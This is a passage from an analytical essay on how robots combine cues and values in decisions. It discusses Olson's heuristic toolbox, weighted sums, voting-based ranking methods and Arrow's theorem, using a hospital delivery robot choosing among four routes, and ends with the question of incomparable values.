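The robot uses one cue per round, starting with the most valid. With only one cue to consider, AGGREGATE passes the scores on unchanged. TAKE eliminates the lowest-scoring rooms, unless all rooms score the same. ACCEPT returns yes when exactly one room is left, and UPDATE ALTERNATIVES keeps only the rooms that were not eliminated. The robot has already found both clean and dirty tableware, so it knows that somebody has been reading but not who.

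| Round | Cue | Scores | Rooms left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Visited | 1 for all four rooms | All four |
| 2 | Habits | 1 for the bedroom and living room, 0 for the office and kitchen | Bedroom, living room |
| 3 | Distance | −8.24 for the bedroom, −0.60 for the living room | Living room |

Distance and doorway status have the same validity, so the robot picks between them at random in the third round. The office has already been eliminated by then, and it would stay eliminated even if the robot were standing in it. The robot can recover from a mistake only by starting a new decision. If the book is not in the living room, the visited cue eliminates that room in the first round of the next search, and the habits cue then leaves only the bedroom.

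Choosing the cue for each round is a smaller decision that the robot makes with the same functions. The alternatives are the unused cues, and the robot scores them only on validity. It takes the cue with the highest validity and accepts it if that validity is at least 0.5. If no cue qualifies, the robot has to search its memory for more. Psychologists call this way of working through cues "take-the-best".

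Once in the room, the robot decides which of six objects to inspect. This time it uses all its cues in a single round and combines them by Dawes' rule, which subtracts the number of negative scores from the number of positive ones and ignores their size. An object gets a positive score if the robot hasn't visited it and another if it isn't in a doorway. The score for the robot's confidence that the object is the book is positive above 50% and negative below. The score for distance is always negative, as it was for rooms. In the table, a score of zero counts as neither positive nor negative.

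| Object | Distance | Not yet visited | Not in a doorway | Confidence that it is the book | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | − | + | 0 | + (0.8) | 1 |
| 2 | − | + | 0 | − (0.2) | −1 |
| 3 | − | 0 | + | − (0.0) | −1 |
| 4 | − | 0 | + | + (0.6) | 1 |
| 5 | − | + | + | + (0.6) | 2 |
| 6 | − | + | + | + (0.6) | 2 |

The robot takes objects 5 and 6, and would do the same if zeros counted as negative. Object 1 is the most likely to be the book, but the robot passes it over because it is in a doorway, where a maintenance rule would make it slow to inspect. Dawes' rule treats confidences of 0.8 and 0.6 the same, so the extra likelihood can't make up for the delay. Whether it should make up for it depends on how long the delay is, which the rule can't take into account.

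The distance column is more troubling. The occupant asked for the book quickly, but every object loses a point for distance, whether it is beside the robot or across the room, so distance doesn't affect the ranking. Olson acknowledges that this cue doesn't suit the rule. Measuring each object against the average distance would fix the problem, because nearby objects would then score above zero. Still, the case weakens the argument that seven components are as good as twelve. The functions accept one another's output, but a cue that works well with one aggregation method can be useless with another, and no step in the procedure reports the mismatch.

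Olson also points out that the robot did more work than it needed to. Recognising a book can take a lot of computing. If the robot had first eliminated the objects it had visited and those in doorways, only objects 5 and 6 would have been left, and it could have skipped recognition for the other four.

### How long the decisions took

Olson ran the scenario 50 times on a laptop. The last column of the table shows the time spent in the functions themselves, excluding memory retrieval.

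| Decision | Times measured | Average total | Spent assembling the procedure | Spent on the functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which room | 50 | 3,690 ms | 281 ms | 135 ms |
| Which cue to use next | 170 | 480 ms | none | 36 ms |
| Which objects | 50 | 579 ms | none | 66 ms |

The room decision took an average of 3.4 rounds, or 170 rounds across the 50 runs, and the robot chose a cue in each round. These figures are consistent with 30 runs of three rounds and 20 of four. In the longer runs, the robot presumably tried doorway status before distance and found that it didn't separate the last two rooms. Three-round decisions took 3,358 ms on average and four-round decisions 4,189 ms, so one uninformative cue added about 0.8 seconds.

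At this speed the robot can choose a room or a route, but Olson rules out using the method to avoid obstacles or hold a conversation. A hospital robot travelling at one metre per second would cover almost four metres in the time the room decision took. That delay would be acceptable in the pharmacy before the robot set off. If a patient stepped into its path, the robot would need a separate, much faster system, and the values built into the slow procedure would not influence what that system did.

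The functions' calculations took less than 4% of the time spent on the room decision. Each function runs as a separate program and exchanges messages with the others through ROS, widely used software for connecting the parts of a robot. Setting up these programs and passing messages took far longer than the calculations. Olson suggests several remedies, including a lighter kind of message and a plan that the robot can modify without restarting it. Kirsch's modules ran a similar loop every tenth of a second on an older, slower processor, which suggests that most of the delay comes from the implementation and that the model could run much faster.

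ASSESS was the slowest function, at 12 to 54 ms, while AGGREGATE, ORDER, TAKE and ACCEPT took 1 to 3 ms each. ASSESS slowed down as the number of alternatives grew, and it took longer in the object decision, which used four cues at once. The cues in the demonstration were simple look-ups, so quick that Olson found it faster to use them all at once. If a cue had to analyse a camera image, ASSESS could easily take up most of the total time, and using one cue at a time would then save much more time than it did here.

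### Assembling the procedure by proof

A robot that meets an unfamiliar kind of decision has to assemble a suitable set of functions. In the demonstration, the robot did this for the room decision, while the other two procedures were ready in advance. Every version of every function came with a formal description of what it needs and what it produces. The robot passed these descriptions to Vampire, a program that searches for logical proofs, which tried to prove that a decision with the required properties could exist. Such a proof must give the steps for reaching that decision. For example, one version of ASSESS produces a table, a version of AGGREGATE accepts that table and produces another, and so on up to an accepted choice. The robot's software converted the proof into a behaviour tree, a branching plan that determines which program runs next and what happens if one fails.

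The only requirement for the room decision was that the procedure choose exactly one room. A proof that it meets this requirement is not evidence that it picks a good room. Similarly, if a hospital robot were required only to choose exactly one route, a procedure that ranked routes by noise and one that ranked them by safety would both meet the requirement.

Assembly took 281 ms in the demonstration, yet Olson concludes that the method is unsuitable for robots. Vampire works in first-order logic, which is only semi-decidable. If a proof exists, the search will find it eventually, but if none exists, the search may never end. After ten seconds without an answer, a robot can't tell whether one will ever come. The problems contained 800 to 1,000 logical statements, and as Olson added components, it became hard to find search settings that worked within the 60 seconds allowed for each attempt.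 An earlier version in a more expressive logic was too difficult for the provers. These difficulties conflict with the model's purpose of letting a robot decide with limited time and information.

The requirements were also a poor guide to choosing components. Olson describes a "minefield" of special cases and missed shortcuts. Suggested replacements include simpler logics with more predictable searches, learning from experience which components work well together, and program synthesis, which generalises from a few working examples. With learning, a robot could start with procedures written by engineers and extend them gradually. But learning needs some signal of success, which people would have to supply when the decision is about values.

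### Deciding how to decide

If the robot has several decision procedures, it has to choose one, and that choice needs a procedure too. So does the choice of that procedure, and so on without end. Psychologists who study heuristics call this the selection problem. It arises at several points in the model, because the robot has to choose its cues, its method of combining them and its stopping rule before it can choose anything else.

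Olson gives up the idea that every one of these choices must be the best possible. At some level the robot uses a fixed method that works well enough, and the regress stops there. Engineers can build this method in, and experience can refine it later. In the book search, the robot picks its cues by validity without checking whether validity is the right basis. Olson also lists some yes-or-no questions that could narrow down the type of procedure, such as whether the robot already knows all the alternatives and whether information is hard to obtain, but has not yet built them into the software.

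This seems right as a reply to the regress, because no agent can justify every step by a further step, and people manage without doing so. But it means the designer has the most influence at the steps that are hardest to see. A hospital may carefully review the scores for its routes and never learn that the robot combines them by a preset rule. That rule can determine the outcome, since the robot takes route B if the rule ranks by safety and route C if it adds the scores.

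The method that ends the regress in the book search doesn't carry over to decisions about values. Validity requires a right answer. The book is in one particular room, but the choice of route is a matter of preference, so the hospital robot has no right routes to check its cues against. The hospital could state an order of priority for the robot to follow when it works through the cues. The procedure would look the same from outside, but its first number would come from the hospital's decision rather than from past results.

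### Can a model this general be wrong?

Kirsch meant the 2019 model for people as well as machines. According to Ross (2019), in *Empiricism, sciences, and engineering*, the paper prompted a methodological debate among its reviewers, and the journal invited commentaries. One issue was falsifiability, the philosopher Karl Popper's requirement that a scientific theory rule out some possible observations. A theory is more informative if it covers many situations and makes precise predictions about them. Kirsch's model covers many situations but predicts little until someone specifies its functions. If one person searches the bedroom first and another the kitchen, some choice of cues and ordering method fits each, so neither observation counts against the model.

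Ross relates the dispute to a tension between models meant for many kinds of thinking system and models meant to predict people, drawing on Herbert Simon's view that science and engineering blur together in the study of the mind. Katsikopoulos shares the worry about falsifiability but defends the attempt. He thinks cognitive scientists mostly test their models in laboratories and give them more information than anyone has outside. A doctor who sees a patient with severe chest pain has to choose a treatment, and a model that outputs only the probability of a heart attack doesn't make that choice.

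His counterexample is operations research, which began as an aid to Allied planning in the Second World War and has always had to produce usable methods. Its practitioners learned to distrust optimisation, because an optimal decision is optimal only within the model that produced it. They sometimes prefer a robust decision, one that still works reasonably well if the model is wrong. By this standard, a general model of decision making can be worth having if it leads to good decisions, whether or not it describes how people think.

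For robots, this defence largely succeeds. A hospital doesn't need its delivery robot to deliberate like a porter. The general model predicts very little, but once someone has fixed the cues, functions and numbers for a particular robot, anybody can work out which route it will take, apart from random tie-breaks, and check whether it does. Olson similarly recommends the model for making decisions, but not for explaining decisions that some unknown process has already made.

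The Kirsch and Olson model is so flexible that knowing a robot uses it is almost no help in predicting what the robot will do. In the hospital example, an ORDER function can select A, B or C depending on which value it puts first, and it selects D if it ranks each route by its lowest score. A safety inspector would have to examine the robot's particular configuration and every new one the robot assembled. The explicit functions make that inspection possible, which is an advantage over a system whose reasons nobody can read, but they don't reduce the number of configurations to inspect.

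Katsikopoulos's other worry, about calibration, is harder to answer. Kirsch got good results in 2016 without carefully optimising the weights, and in 2017 set them with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies the weights and keeps the versions that do best. This worked because a simulator can measure journey time and how smoothly the robot moves. A hospital would have to set the weight for a patient's sleep itself, because a simulator can't measure what that sleep is worth.

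Whether the procedure is worth the effort depends on how it compares with the alternatives. Olson notes that a general method will usually perform worse than a specialised one on any single problem, so he recommends comparing general methods with each other across a range of problems. So far, tests of the full procedure cover only a few decisions in one simulated apartment.

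## Combining several values into one ranking

The part of Olson's model that ranks alternatives on several values at once has hardly been tested. In all three of the household robot's decisions, ORDER only had to sort a single column of scores. The hospital robot has three columns, and each ranks the four routes differently. The table repeats the scores and adds the results of five ways of combining them.

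| Route | Timeliness | Safety | Quiet | Sum | Lowest score | Product | Borda points | Copeland score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 5 | 16 | 2 | 90 | 4 | −1 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 1 | 54 | 5 | +1 |
| C | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 3 | 135 | 4 | −1 |
| D | 4 | 6 | 6 | 16 | 4 | 144 | 5 | +1 |

Route C has the highest sum of scores, while D has the highest minimum score and the highest product. B and D tie under both the Borda and Copeland voting methods. A robot that ranks by safety first chooses B, and one that ranks by timeliness first chooses A. Each route wins under some method that a sensible engineer might use, so the hospital needs to know what each method assumes.

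### What a weight means

A route's weighted sum is t × timeliness + s × safety + q × quiet, where t, s and q are the weights. The route with the highest sum wins. With all three weights at 1, C wins by one point.

Weights work as exchange rates between values. If s is twice t, the robot will give up as much as two points of timeliness for one point of safety. On the hospital's scale, a point of safety stands for two close passes. If a point of timeliness stands for one minute, equal weights mean that the robot will accept up to a minute's delay to avoid two close passes, whether or not anyone at the hospital has considered that trade-off.

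A nurse who calls safety "twice as important as speed" hasn't said how many close passes she would trade for how many minutes. Earlier, widening the safety scale from 20 close passes to 40 changed the winner from C to A. Each point then stood for four close passes, so each pass counted half as much at the same weight. Doubling the safety weight restores C's one-point lead, with 27 points to 26 for each of the others.

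Decision analysts often use swing weighting, which bases each weight on how much it matters to move a value from the bottom of its range to the top. The hospital imagines a route that scores 0 on everything and chooses the value it would most like to raise to 10. Suppose it chooses safety, where the full swing is from twenty close passes to none, and gives that swing 100 points. If the full swings on timeliness and quiet are each worth half as much, each gets 50. Dividing by the total of 200 gives weights of 0.5 for safety and 0.25 for each of the others. B then ranks first with 6.25, ahead of C and D with 5.5 each and A with 4.5.

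Even with good weights, a weighted sum always lets a high score on one value make up for a low score on another. It also counts a point on one value the same whatever the other scores are. A hospital might put up with a noisy route or a dangerous one but object strongly to a route that is both, and no set of weights can express that extra objection.

### Why no weights lead to D

D can't win under a weighted sum, whatever the weights, as long as none is negative and at least one is above zero. To see why, imagine a blend made of 35% of B's scores and 65% of C's:

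- Timeliness: 0.35 × 6 + 0.65 × 3 = 4.05, against 4 for D.
- Safety: 0.35 × 9 + 0.65 × 5 = 6.4, against 6 for D.
- Quiet: 0.35 × 1 + 0.65 × 9 = 6.2, against 6 for D.

The blend is better than D on every value, so its weighted total is higher than D's. The blend's total is 35% of B's total plus 65% of C's, so it can't exceed the larger of the two. B or C must therefore have a higher total than D. D is still Pareto-optimal, because the blend is not an actual route.

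Whether this counts against weighted sums depends on what the hospital cares about. The robot makes forty deliveries a day and can split them between routes. If it sent 14 by B and 26 by C, it would make 288 close passes a day, compared with 320 if it always took D, and its average scores for timeliness and quiet would also be better. A hospital that cares only about daily averages therefore has no reason to choose D. But if the hospital cares about each trip, it may well prefer D, because 14 deliveries would otherwise go by B, which scores 1 for quiet, and a patient woken by one of them doesn't benefit from quieter trips past other rooms.

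A fairly small difference in scores can also change the result. If D scored 5 for timeliness instead of 4, weights of 1, 1 and 0.9 would make it the winner. An engineer who tunes weights by trial and error may keep getting A, B or C and can't easily tell whether no weights would select D or the right ones haven't been tried yet.

The same limit applies when robots plan paths. In *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems using Weighted Maximization*, Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora (2023) planned paths around two obstacles, trading path length against closeness to the obstacles. A weighted sum could not find many of the best trade-offs, whatever the weights. In general, it can find a Pareto-optimal path only if the path lies on the side of the convex hull that faces better scores. The convex hull is the shape of a tight wrapping around all the available trade-offs. For the hospital's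 routes, the side facing better scores is the flat triangle between A, B and C. D is also a corner of the wrapping, but it is behind that triangle.

### Judging a route by its worst score

The robot chooses D if it compares only each route's lowest score and takes the route where that score is highest. This method protects against a very bad result on any one value. It requires scores to be comparable across values, so that a 4 for timeliness is as bad as a 4 for safety. On the wider safety scale, A's safety score rises from 2 to 6 and A's lowest score becomes 5, so the robot chooses A instead.

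The method also ignores every score except the lowest. A route that scored 4 for timeliness and 10 for everything else would tie with a route that scored 4 throughout, and would lose to one that scored 5 throughout. Designers can break such ties by comparing the second-lowest scores, but the first route would still lose to the one that scored 5 throughout.

A more flexible, weighted version, which engineers call the weighted maximum, multiplies each route's shortfall from 10 on each value by a weight. The robot then chooses the route whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. Unlike the weighted sum, this method can select any Pareto-optimal route. For example, D's shortfalls are 6, 4 and 4, so weights of 1/6, 1/4 and 1/4 make all its weighted shortfalls equal to 1. Every other route falls further short than D on at least one value, so its largest weighted shortfall is above 1 and the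 robot chooses D. Weights set the same way for A, B or C would select that route instead.

Wilde and colleagues tried 200 random sets of weights on each of four simulated planning problems and counted the distinct trade-offs each method found.

| Problem | Weighted sum | Weighted maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Path around two obstacles | 9 | 17 |
| Self-driving car near a human driver | 22 | 29 |
| Path on a map, total closeness to obstacles | 11 | 40 |
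| Path on a map, closest approach to an obstacle | 6 | 10 |

Kalavadia, Dutta and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Multi-Objective Planning with Weighted Maximization using Large Neighbourhood Search*, found a larger gap between the weighted sum and the weighted maximum in a cluttered indoor map. Across 2,000 random weightings of path length and closeness to obstacles, the weighted sum found 15 Pareto-optimal paths and the weighted maximum found 69. With risk as a third objective, they found 37 and 74. Coverage of the trade-off space differed much less, rising from 0.68 with the weighted sum to 0.77 with the weighted maximum for two objectives, and from 0.77 to 0.79 for three. This suggests that many of the extra paths were close to ones the weighted sum had already found, but some passed between obstacles where no weighted-sum path went.

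The weighted maximum can find paths that the weighted sum misses, but it takes more computing time. Finding the best path on a map by weighted maximum is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case quickly, whereas the weighted sum needs only a standard shortest-path search. For a simulated robot arm in a kitchen, an exact solver took an average of 1,048 seconds. Kalavadia and colleagues cut this to 2.7 seconds with an approximate search whose results were about 1% worse. *Multi-Objective Kinodynamic Motion Planning with Asymptotic Pareto Optimality* (2026) notes that each set of weights still produces only one path. Finding the whole range of paths therefore requires a new search for every weighting.

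None of this affects how much computation the robot needs to choose among four routes it already has, which takes a few multiplications. It matters if the planner that generates the routes uses a weighted sum, because the planner might then never produce route D. The experiments measured how many trade-offs a robot could reach, but not whether anyone wanted the additional ones.

### Putting one value first

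A lexicographic order ranks the routes by the most important value and uses the next value only to break ties. With safety first, the order is B, D, C, A. With timeliness first, it is A, B, D, C, and with quiet first, it is C, D, A, B. The hospital has to say which value comes first, but not how much of one value is worth giving up for another. Changing the limits of the scales doesn't affect the ranking.

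If a robot compares options on its most important value first and uses lesser values only to break ties, no gain on a lesser value can make up for even the smallest loss on the first. A robot that puts safety first in this way would take the slowest and loudest route in the building to avoid one close pass. When three values are scored in whole numbers from 0 to 10, a weighted sum with weights of 121, 11 and 1 gives the same ranking, but few people who say "safety comes first" would agree to those weights. One extra point on safety adds 121 to the total, while a full 10 points on both lesser values adds only 120.

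Precise measurements make the problem worse because they rarely tie. No two hospital routes tie on any value, so the second and third values have no influence. A designer might treat safety scores within three points of each other as equal and use quietness to break the tie. D then beats B, because they are three points apart on safety and D is quieter. C beats D in the same way. But B is four points safer than C, so B beats C and the ranking goes in a circle. Fixed bands, such as low, medium and high, avoid the circle because each route belongs to only one band. But they still treat a 4 and a 6 as equal while separating a 6 from a 7.

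Robotics researchers have long tried to replace fixed priorities. In *Rational Handling of Multiple Goals for Mobile Robots*, Goodwin and Simmons (1993) had an office robot order its goals by net present value, an accounting measure that puts costs, benefits and delays on one scale. Their examples show advantages over fixed priorities, but the method requires everything being compared to fit on that scale.

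### Treating each value as a voter

If the hospital trusts the order of the routes on each value but not the size of the gaps between them, the robot can treat each value's ranking as a ballot. Under the Borda count, an eighteenth-century election method, a route gets one point on each value for every other route it beats. D beats one route on timeliness, two on safety and two on quiet, for a total of 5. B also has 5, and A and C have 4 each.

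Copeland's method compares two routes at a time. The route that is better on more values wins, and each route's score is its wins minus its losses. Route B beats C and D but loses to A, and route D beats A and C but loses to B, so both score +1.

Copeland's method and the Borda count often agree, but they can produce different rankings. Suppose one of four routes is the fastest and the safest but also the loudest. It beats every other route by two values to one, so Copeland's method puts it first. A rival that is second on speed and safety and first on quiet has 7 Borda points against 6, so the Borda count puts the rival first. The difference matters for anyone using Olson's toolbox, which includes a component named after Copeland. According to its description, the robot goes value by value, counting how many alternatives are worse than a given one and subtracting how many are better. Taken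 literally, that produces the Borda ranking.

Olson's toolbox also has a component that counts, for each alternative, how many others it beats or equals on every value. All four routes would tie on this count because they are all Pareto-optimal.

#### Going round in circles

Now suppose a locked door rules out route D. A is faster and quieter than B, so it wins that comparison by two values to one. B is faster and safer than C, and C is safer and quieter than A. Majority rule therefore puts A above B, B above C, and C above A. This is a cycle, so majority rule doesn't rank the three routes, even though each value by itself does. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles among voters in 1785.

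With D gone, A, B and C tie at 3 Borda points each. When the door reopens, B gains two points because it is faster and safer than D, while A gains only one, for being faster. B now ranks ahead of A, although neither route has changed.

D may carry information about A and B, but that information depends on which routes happen to exist. On safety, both C and D fall between A and B, which hints that B is much safer than A. However, if the robot adds a slightly worse copy of D, with scores of 3.9, 5.9 and 5.9, D rises to 8 Borda points and B only to 7, so a route that nobody should take breaks their tie for first place. Discarding dominated routes first prevents this particular error. So does Copeland's method, because B and D both beat the copy and stay level.

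Another of Olson's components compares two routes, keeps the winner and compares it with the next route. If the robot looks at the routes in the order A, B, C, D, then A beats B, C beats A, and D beats C, so D wins. If the order is B, C, D, A, then A wins. Any of the four can win under some order, so the result may depend on how the map software lists the corridors.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in the early 1950s that no method can remove all these difficulties if it works only from rankings. Arrow had voters and candidates in mind. Translated to a robot with at least two values and three routes, the theorem states that no method can meet all four of these conditions:

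- **Any rankings will do.** The method produces a complete and transitive ranking however the routes rank on the individual values.
- **Agreement counts.** If X ranks above Y on every value, X ranks above Y in the result.
- **Third routes don't matter.** The order of X and Y in the result depends only on their order on each value.
- **No value dictates.** There is no single value whose strict preferences always carry over into the result, whatever the other values favour.

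Routes A, B and C show where the conflict comes from. Suppose that timeliness and safety together settle every comparison on which they agree. B is faster and safer than C, so B ranks above C. If A also ranks above C, timeliness has overridden the other two values, because C is safer and quieter than A. If A doesn't rank above C, it must rank below B, and safety has overridden the other two, because A is faster and quieter than B. Arrow's full proof starts with all the values together and repeats this kind of step until one value is left. It also shows that a value that can override the others for one pair of routes can do so for every pair.

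Each ranking method violates one of the conditions. Majority voting can fail to produce a transitive ranking. Under the Borda count and Copeland's method, the order of two routes can depend on a third route. A lexicographic order meets the first three conditions, but whenever two routes differ on the top value, that value alone determines their order.

The theorem applies to the hospital if its cues only rank the corridors. Using scores may not avoid the problem, because Amartya Sen later showed that the impossibility remains if each value has its own arbitrary zero and unit and nothing connects one scale to another. Being able to compare scores across values helps. A weighted sum requires knowing how many points of one value are worth one point of another, and the worst-score method requires knowing whether a 4 on one value is worse than a 5 on another. With fixed scales, both methods then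 meet all the other conditions, and adding or removing D doesn't change the order of A and B.

The problem also doesn't arise when the rankings are similar enough. With an odd number of values and no ties, majority voting can't produce a cycle if every set of three routes includes one that isn't the worst of the three on any value. A, B and C don't meet this condition, because A is the least safe, B the loudest and C the slowest. A robot could also leave some routes uncompared instead of ranking them all.

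Arrow's conditions are less compelling for values than for voters. A dictator is objectionable among citizens with equal claims, but a hospital may reasonably want safety to overrule quiet every time. It is harder for a robot to do without the condition that its ranking of two routes must not depend on a third. Corridors open and close all day, and staff would struggle to understand why a door closing on a route the robot wasn't taking had changed its ranking of two others.

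### Is there only one valid average?

Wolfert (2026), in *Unique Preference Aggregation in Design and Decision Making*, argues that common averaging methods rank options inconsistently and that only one method is valid. For each criterion, that method subtracts the available options' average score from each option's score, then divides by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. It then takes the weighted sum of each option's results, which are called z-scores.

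One of Wolfert's examples compares two jobs, with a weight of 0.6 on growth and 0.4 on salary. Job A scores 15 for growth and pays €50,000, and Job B scores 20 and pays €45,000. With salaries in euros, A wins by 20,009 to 18,012. With salaries in thousands of euros, B wins by 30 to 29. The unchanged salary weight causes this reversal, not the weighted sum itself. Keeping the weight at 0.4 after changing the unit makes each euro count a thousandth as much. A weight of 0.4 per euro equals 400 per thousand euros, and with that correction A wins both times.

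The z-scores remove the units, but with only two options they also remove the size of the difference. One option gets +1 and the other −1 on each criterion, however far apart they are, so Job B would still win if Job A paid a million euros.

Wolfert's method is no more stable than the Borda count when the options change. With equal weights, it ranks the four hospital routes B, A, C, D. If the last-placed route, D, becomes unavailable, A moves ahead of B into first place. If the robot compares only two routes at a time, the method becomes majority voting and produces the same cycle. One of Wolfert's own tables has a similar problem. Its third and fourth designs score −0.39 and −0.44, but without the top-ranked design they score −0.23 and −0.12, which reverses their order.

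Wolfert holds that preferences always depend on the available options, and so might accept these reversals. This position is defensible for an architect with a final list of designs, but it suits a robot badly because the robot's options change with its surroundings, for example when somebody moves a trolley.

The claim that the method is unique also has a gap. Wolfert's axioms require a common unit for all criteria, but they don't imply that the unit must be the standard deviation. Dividing by the range between the best and worst scores also gives a linear scale. Wolfert rejects this method because it lacks a common zero, but moving a scale's zero adds the same amount to every option's score and can't change their order. The two methods rank options differently only because their units differ, and choosing the unit amounts to choosing the weights.

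Wolfert is right that different averages can produce different rankings. The weighted geometric mean, which multiplies scores instead of adding them, penalises low scores more heavily than the ordinary mean does. With equal weights, it ranks the routes by the products in the first table, so D comes first. However, multiplying scores requires scales with a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every safety score leaves the order of the sums unchanged but puts A first by product. The two means also differ in how far they let a good score make up for a bad one, and a hospital can decide how much of that it wants to allow.

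In *Ordering Is Not Deciding*, Özer and Wolfert (2026) raise a separate concern about robots that discard dominated options before ranking. In some of the six small problems they constructed, this step removed the option people wanted most, because more of a quantity was not always better. People on a ward might want a robot to be quiet but not silent, so that they can hear it coming. A filter that always favours fewer decibels could discard that robot's best route. The filter is safe if higher scores always mean more of what people want, which is Olson's convention, and if people who disagree about the ideal noise level each get their own column.

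### What robots have done with several criteria

Rosenblatt's *DAMN* (1997) describes the Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, in which separate software modules vote on a vehicle's possible actions. For steering, for example, each module votes for or against every turn in a fixed list. An arbiter weights the votes by each module's priority, adds them up and sends the winning command to the vehicle (CMU Robotics Institute, *DAMN*). Because the arbiter chooses among commands, it never has to average them. If one module favours passing a tree on the left and another favours the right, averaging their commands would steer the vehicle straight into it.

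*Combining Multiple Goals in a Behavior-Based Architecture* (Rosenblatt and Thorpe, 1995) reports that its system handled road following, cross-country driving and remote control while avoiding obstacles. The system chooses commands by a weighted sum of votes. Arrow's theorem doesn't apply because the arbiter can compare the sizes of the votes, but a command in D's position could never win under a weighted sum.

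*Exploration strategies based on Multi-Criteria Decision Making for search and rescue* (Basilico and Amigoni, 2011) tested a more flexible method on simulated robots that search an unknown building for victims. At each step, a robot chooses which edge of the mapped area to visit next, based on how much new area it is likely to see there, how close the location is, and how likely it is to be able to send data back.

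The method, the Choquet integral, gives a weight to every group of criteria as well as to each criterion. It takes an option's scores from lowest to highest. The lowest score counts in full because the option scores at least that much on every criterion. Each increase to the next score is multiplied by the weight of the group of criteria that reach that score. In the hospital example, suppose each value alone has a weight of 0.2, each pair 0.5 and all three together 1. D then scores 4 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 = 5. C scores 3 × 1 + 2 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.2 = 4.8, A scores 4.3 and B scores 4.1. D ranks first because a pair of values has a greater weight than the sum of its members' weights, which rewards balanced routes.

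Basilico and Amigoni gave new area a weight of 0.5 and closeness 0.3, but gave the two together 0.95, so a location that offered both got a bonus. They gave closeness and communication together less than the sum of their separate weights, because the two overlap. The drawback is that n criteria require 2ⁿ − 2 weights, which is 6 for three criteria and 1,022 for ten. Basilico and Amigoni set their weights by hand and described the search for a best set as an ill-posed problem.

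Experiments compared the Choquet method with three others: a rescue-competition team's formula (new area × chance of communication ÷ distance), a weighted sum of new area and distance, and going to the nearest location. One or two robots explored two buildings, in ten 20-minute runs per set-up. In a cluttered building with many rooms, going to the nearest location did significantly worse than the other three methods, which didn't differ significantly from one another. In a more open building, the Choquet method mapped significantly more area than the competition formula and the nearest-location rule, but its lead over the weighted sum was of borderline significance.

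Basilico and Amigoni attribute the difference to the choices available. A single robot in the cluttered building had about 30 locations to choose from at each step, most of them similar. In the open building it had about five, and one was often much better than the rest. Using several criteria instead of one clearly helped in both buildings, but combining them in a more sophisticated way had a smaller and less certain benefit. Ten runs are too few to rule out modest differences. Basilico and Amigoni also cite an earlier exploration method that performed about equally well with any weight on distance from 0.01 to 50.

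Changing the weights during a run had mixed results. One version favoured new area for the first ten minutes and nearby locations for the last ten. It did best in the cluttered building, but in the open one it sent robots on long trips to places that had less new area than estimated. All the Choquet versions also scaled each criterion by the best and worst locations currently available, so a new location could change the order of two others, as it can with z-scores. Taillandier and Stinckwich's *Using the PROMETHEE Multi-Criteria Decision Making Method to Define New Exploration Strategies* addresses the same kind of problem with a method that compares locations in pairs on each criterion.

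In these experiments, engineers could judge the weights by how much area a robot had mapped after 20 minutes. They can't judge the hospital's weights by counting deliveries or close passes, because those weights have to determine how much a close pass matters compared with a minute's delay or a patient's sleep.

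## Values that share no common scale

Suppose the hospital declines to set those weights. The staff agree that injuries and delays are both bad, but nobody will say how many minutes of delay one injury is worth, and some think the question has no answer. If they are right, safety and timeliness are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale measures both. This does not by itself make routes A and B incomparable. Two alternatives are incomparable when neither is better than the other and they are not equally good.

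Philosophers often use "incommensurable" for options that can't be ranked. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* applies the word to the options themselves, and so does Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*. Wang points out that this relation depends on what the chooser prefers. A shopper may be indifferent between a bag of three apples and four oranges and a bag of one apple and seven oranges, or may be unable to rank the two bags. Apples and oranges differ in kind in both cases, so that difference doesn't determine whether the shopper is indifferent or unable to rank the bags.

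A choice between values that share no common scale can still be easy. If one route took an hour longer than another and the difference in noise was barely audible, the staff would reject the longer, quieter route without working out how many minutes a decibel is worth. Both routes are Pareto-optimal, though, so a robot that discards only dominated routes would keep both. Comparison can also fail within a single value. A brief, loud beep and a long, low hum both disturb a quiet ward, and it may be hard to say which is worse.

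Olson's model allows incommensurable values, and Olson gives human life as an example of something hard to price. But the model rules out incomparable alternatives, because ORDER must rank or tie every pair. A robot built this way cannot report that it is unable to rank two routes. The closest it can come is to treat them as tied, and if TAKE can't keep all the tied alternatives, Olson's components pick among them at random.

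### The small-improvement argument

The usual argument that some alternatives are incomparable relies on a slight improvement to one of them. Here, A+ is route A with a quicker door that saves ten seconds.

1. A is neither better nor worse than B.
2. A+ is better than A.
3. A+ is not better than B.
4. Therefore, A and B are not equally good.

If A and B were equally good, anything better than A would also be better than B, but A+ is better than A and not better than B. A head nurse who can't choose between A and B could use this to test her own preferences. She was indifferent if the ten-second improvement to A settles the choice, but not if she is as torn as before. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) gives an example of each case. One extra dollar decides the choice between two pots of ten dollars. It may not decide the choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding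 album, and then the person has what Thornley calls a preferential gap.

The ranking methods in the last section treat the ten-second saving differently. Under equal weights, A and B tie, and the faster door puts A ahead. Under the Borda count, B and D tie, and making D ten seconds faster leaves them tied because D still doesn't overtake another route on timeliness. A tie in ORDER's output can therefore reflect either equality or a gap in the comparison, and the later functions cannot distinguish the two.

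Some philosophers reply that the nurse doesn't know the true ranking, and that B may be slightly better than both A and A+. Wang answers with Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. He could have known exactly what each choice would achieve and still have been torn. Ignorance about consequences therefore can't explain his difficulty, but he might still not have known how much each consequence mattered. That explanation is less convincing for the hospital, where the ranking depends on what people value and there may be no further fact to discover. The nurse could still be wrong about her own priorities, and she might realize this after living with the robot for a month.

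Others blame vagueness. Just as some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even after their hairs are counted, "better than" may have borderline cases in which "A is better than B" is neither true nor false. *The small improvement argument* (2008) concludes that the argument can't distinguish such cases from incomparability. Chang's *Possibility of parity* (2002) rejects the objection. The best-known attempt to show that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability, by John Broome, relies on a principle to which other philosophers have found many counterexamples, and the dispute is still open.

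A designer can build the same robot whichever side is right. Suppose the hospital gives timeliness and quiet a weight of 1 each but specifies only that safety's weight is between 0.5 and 1.5.

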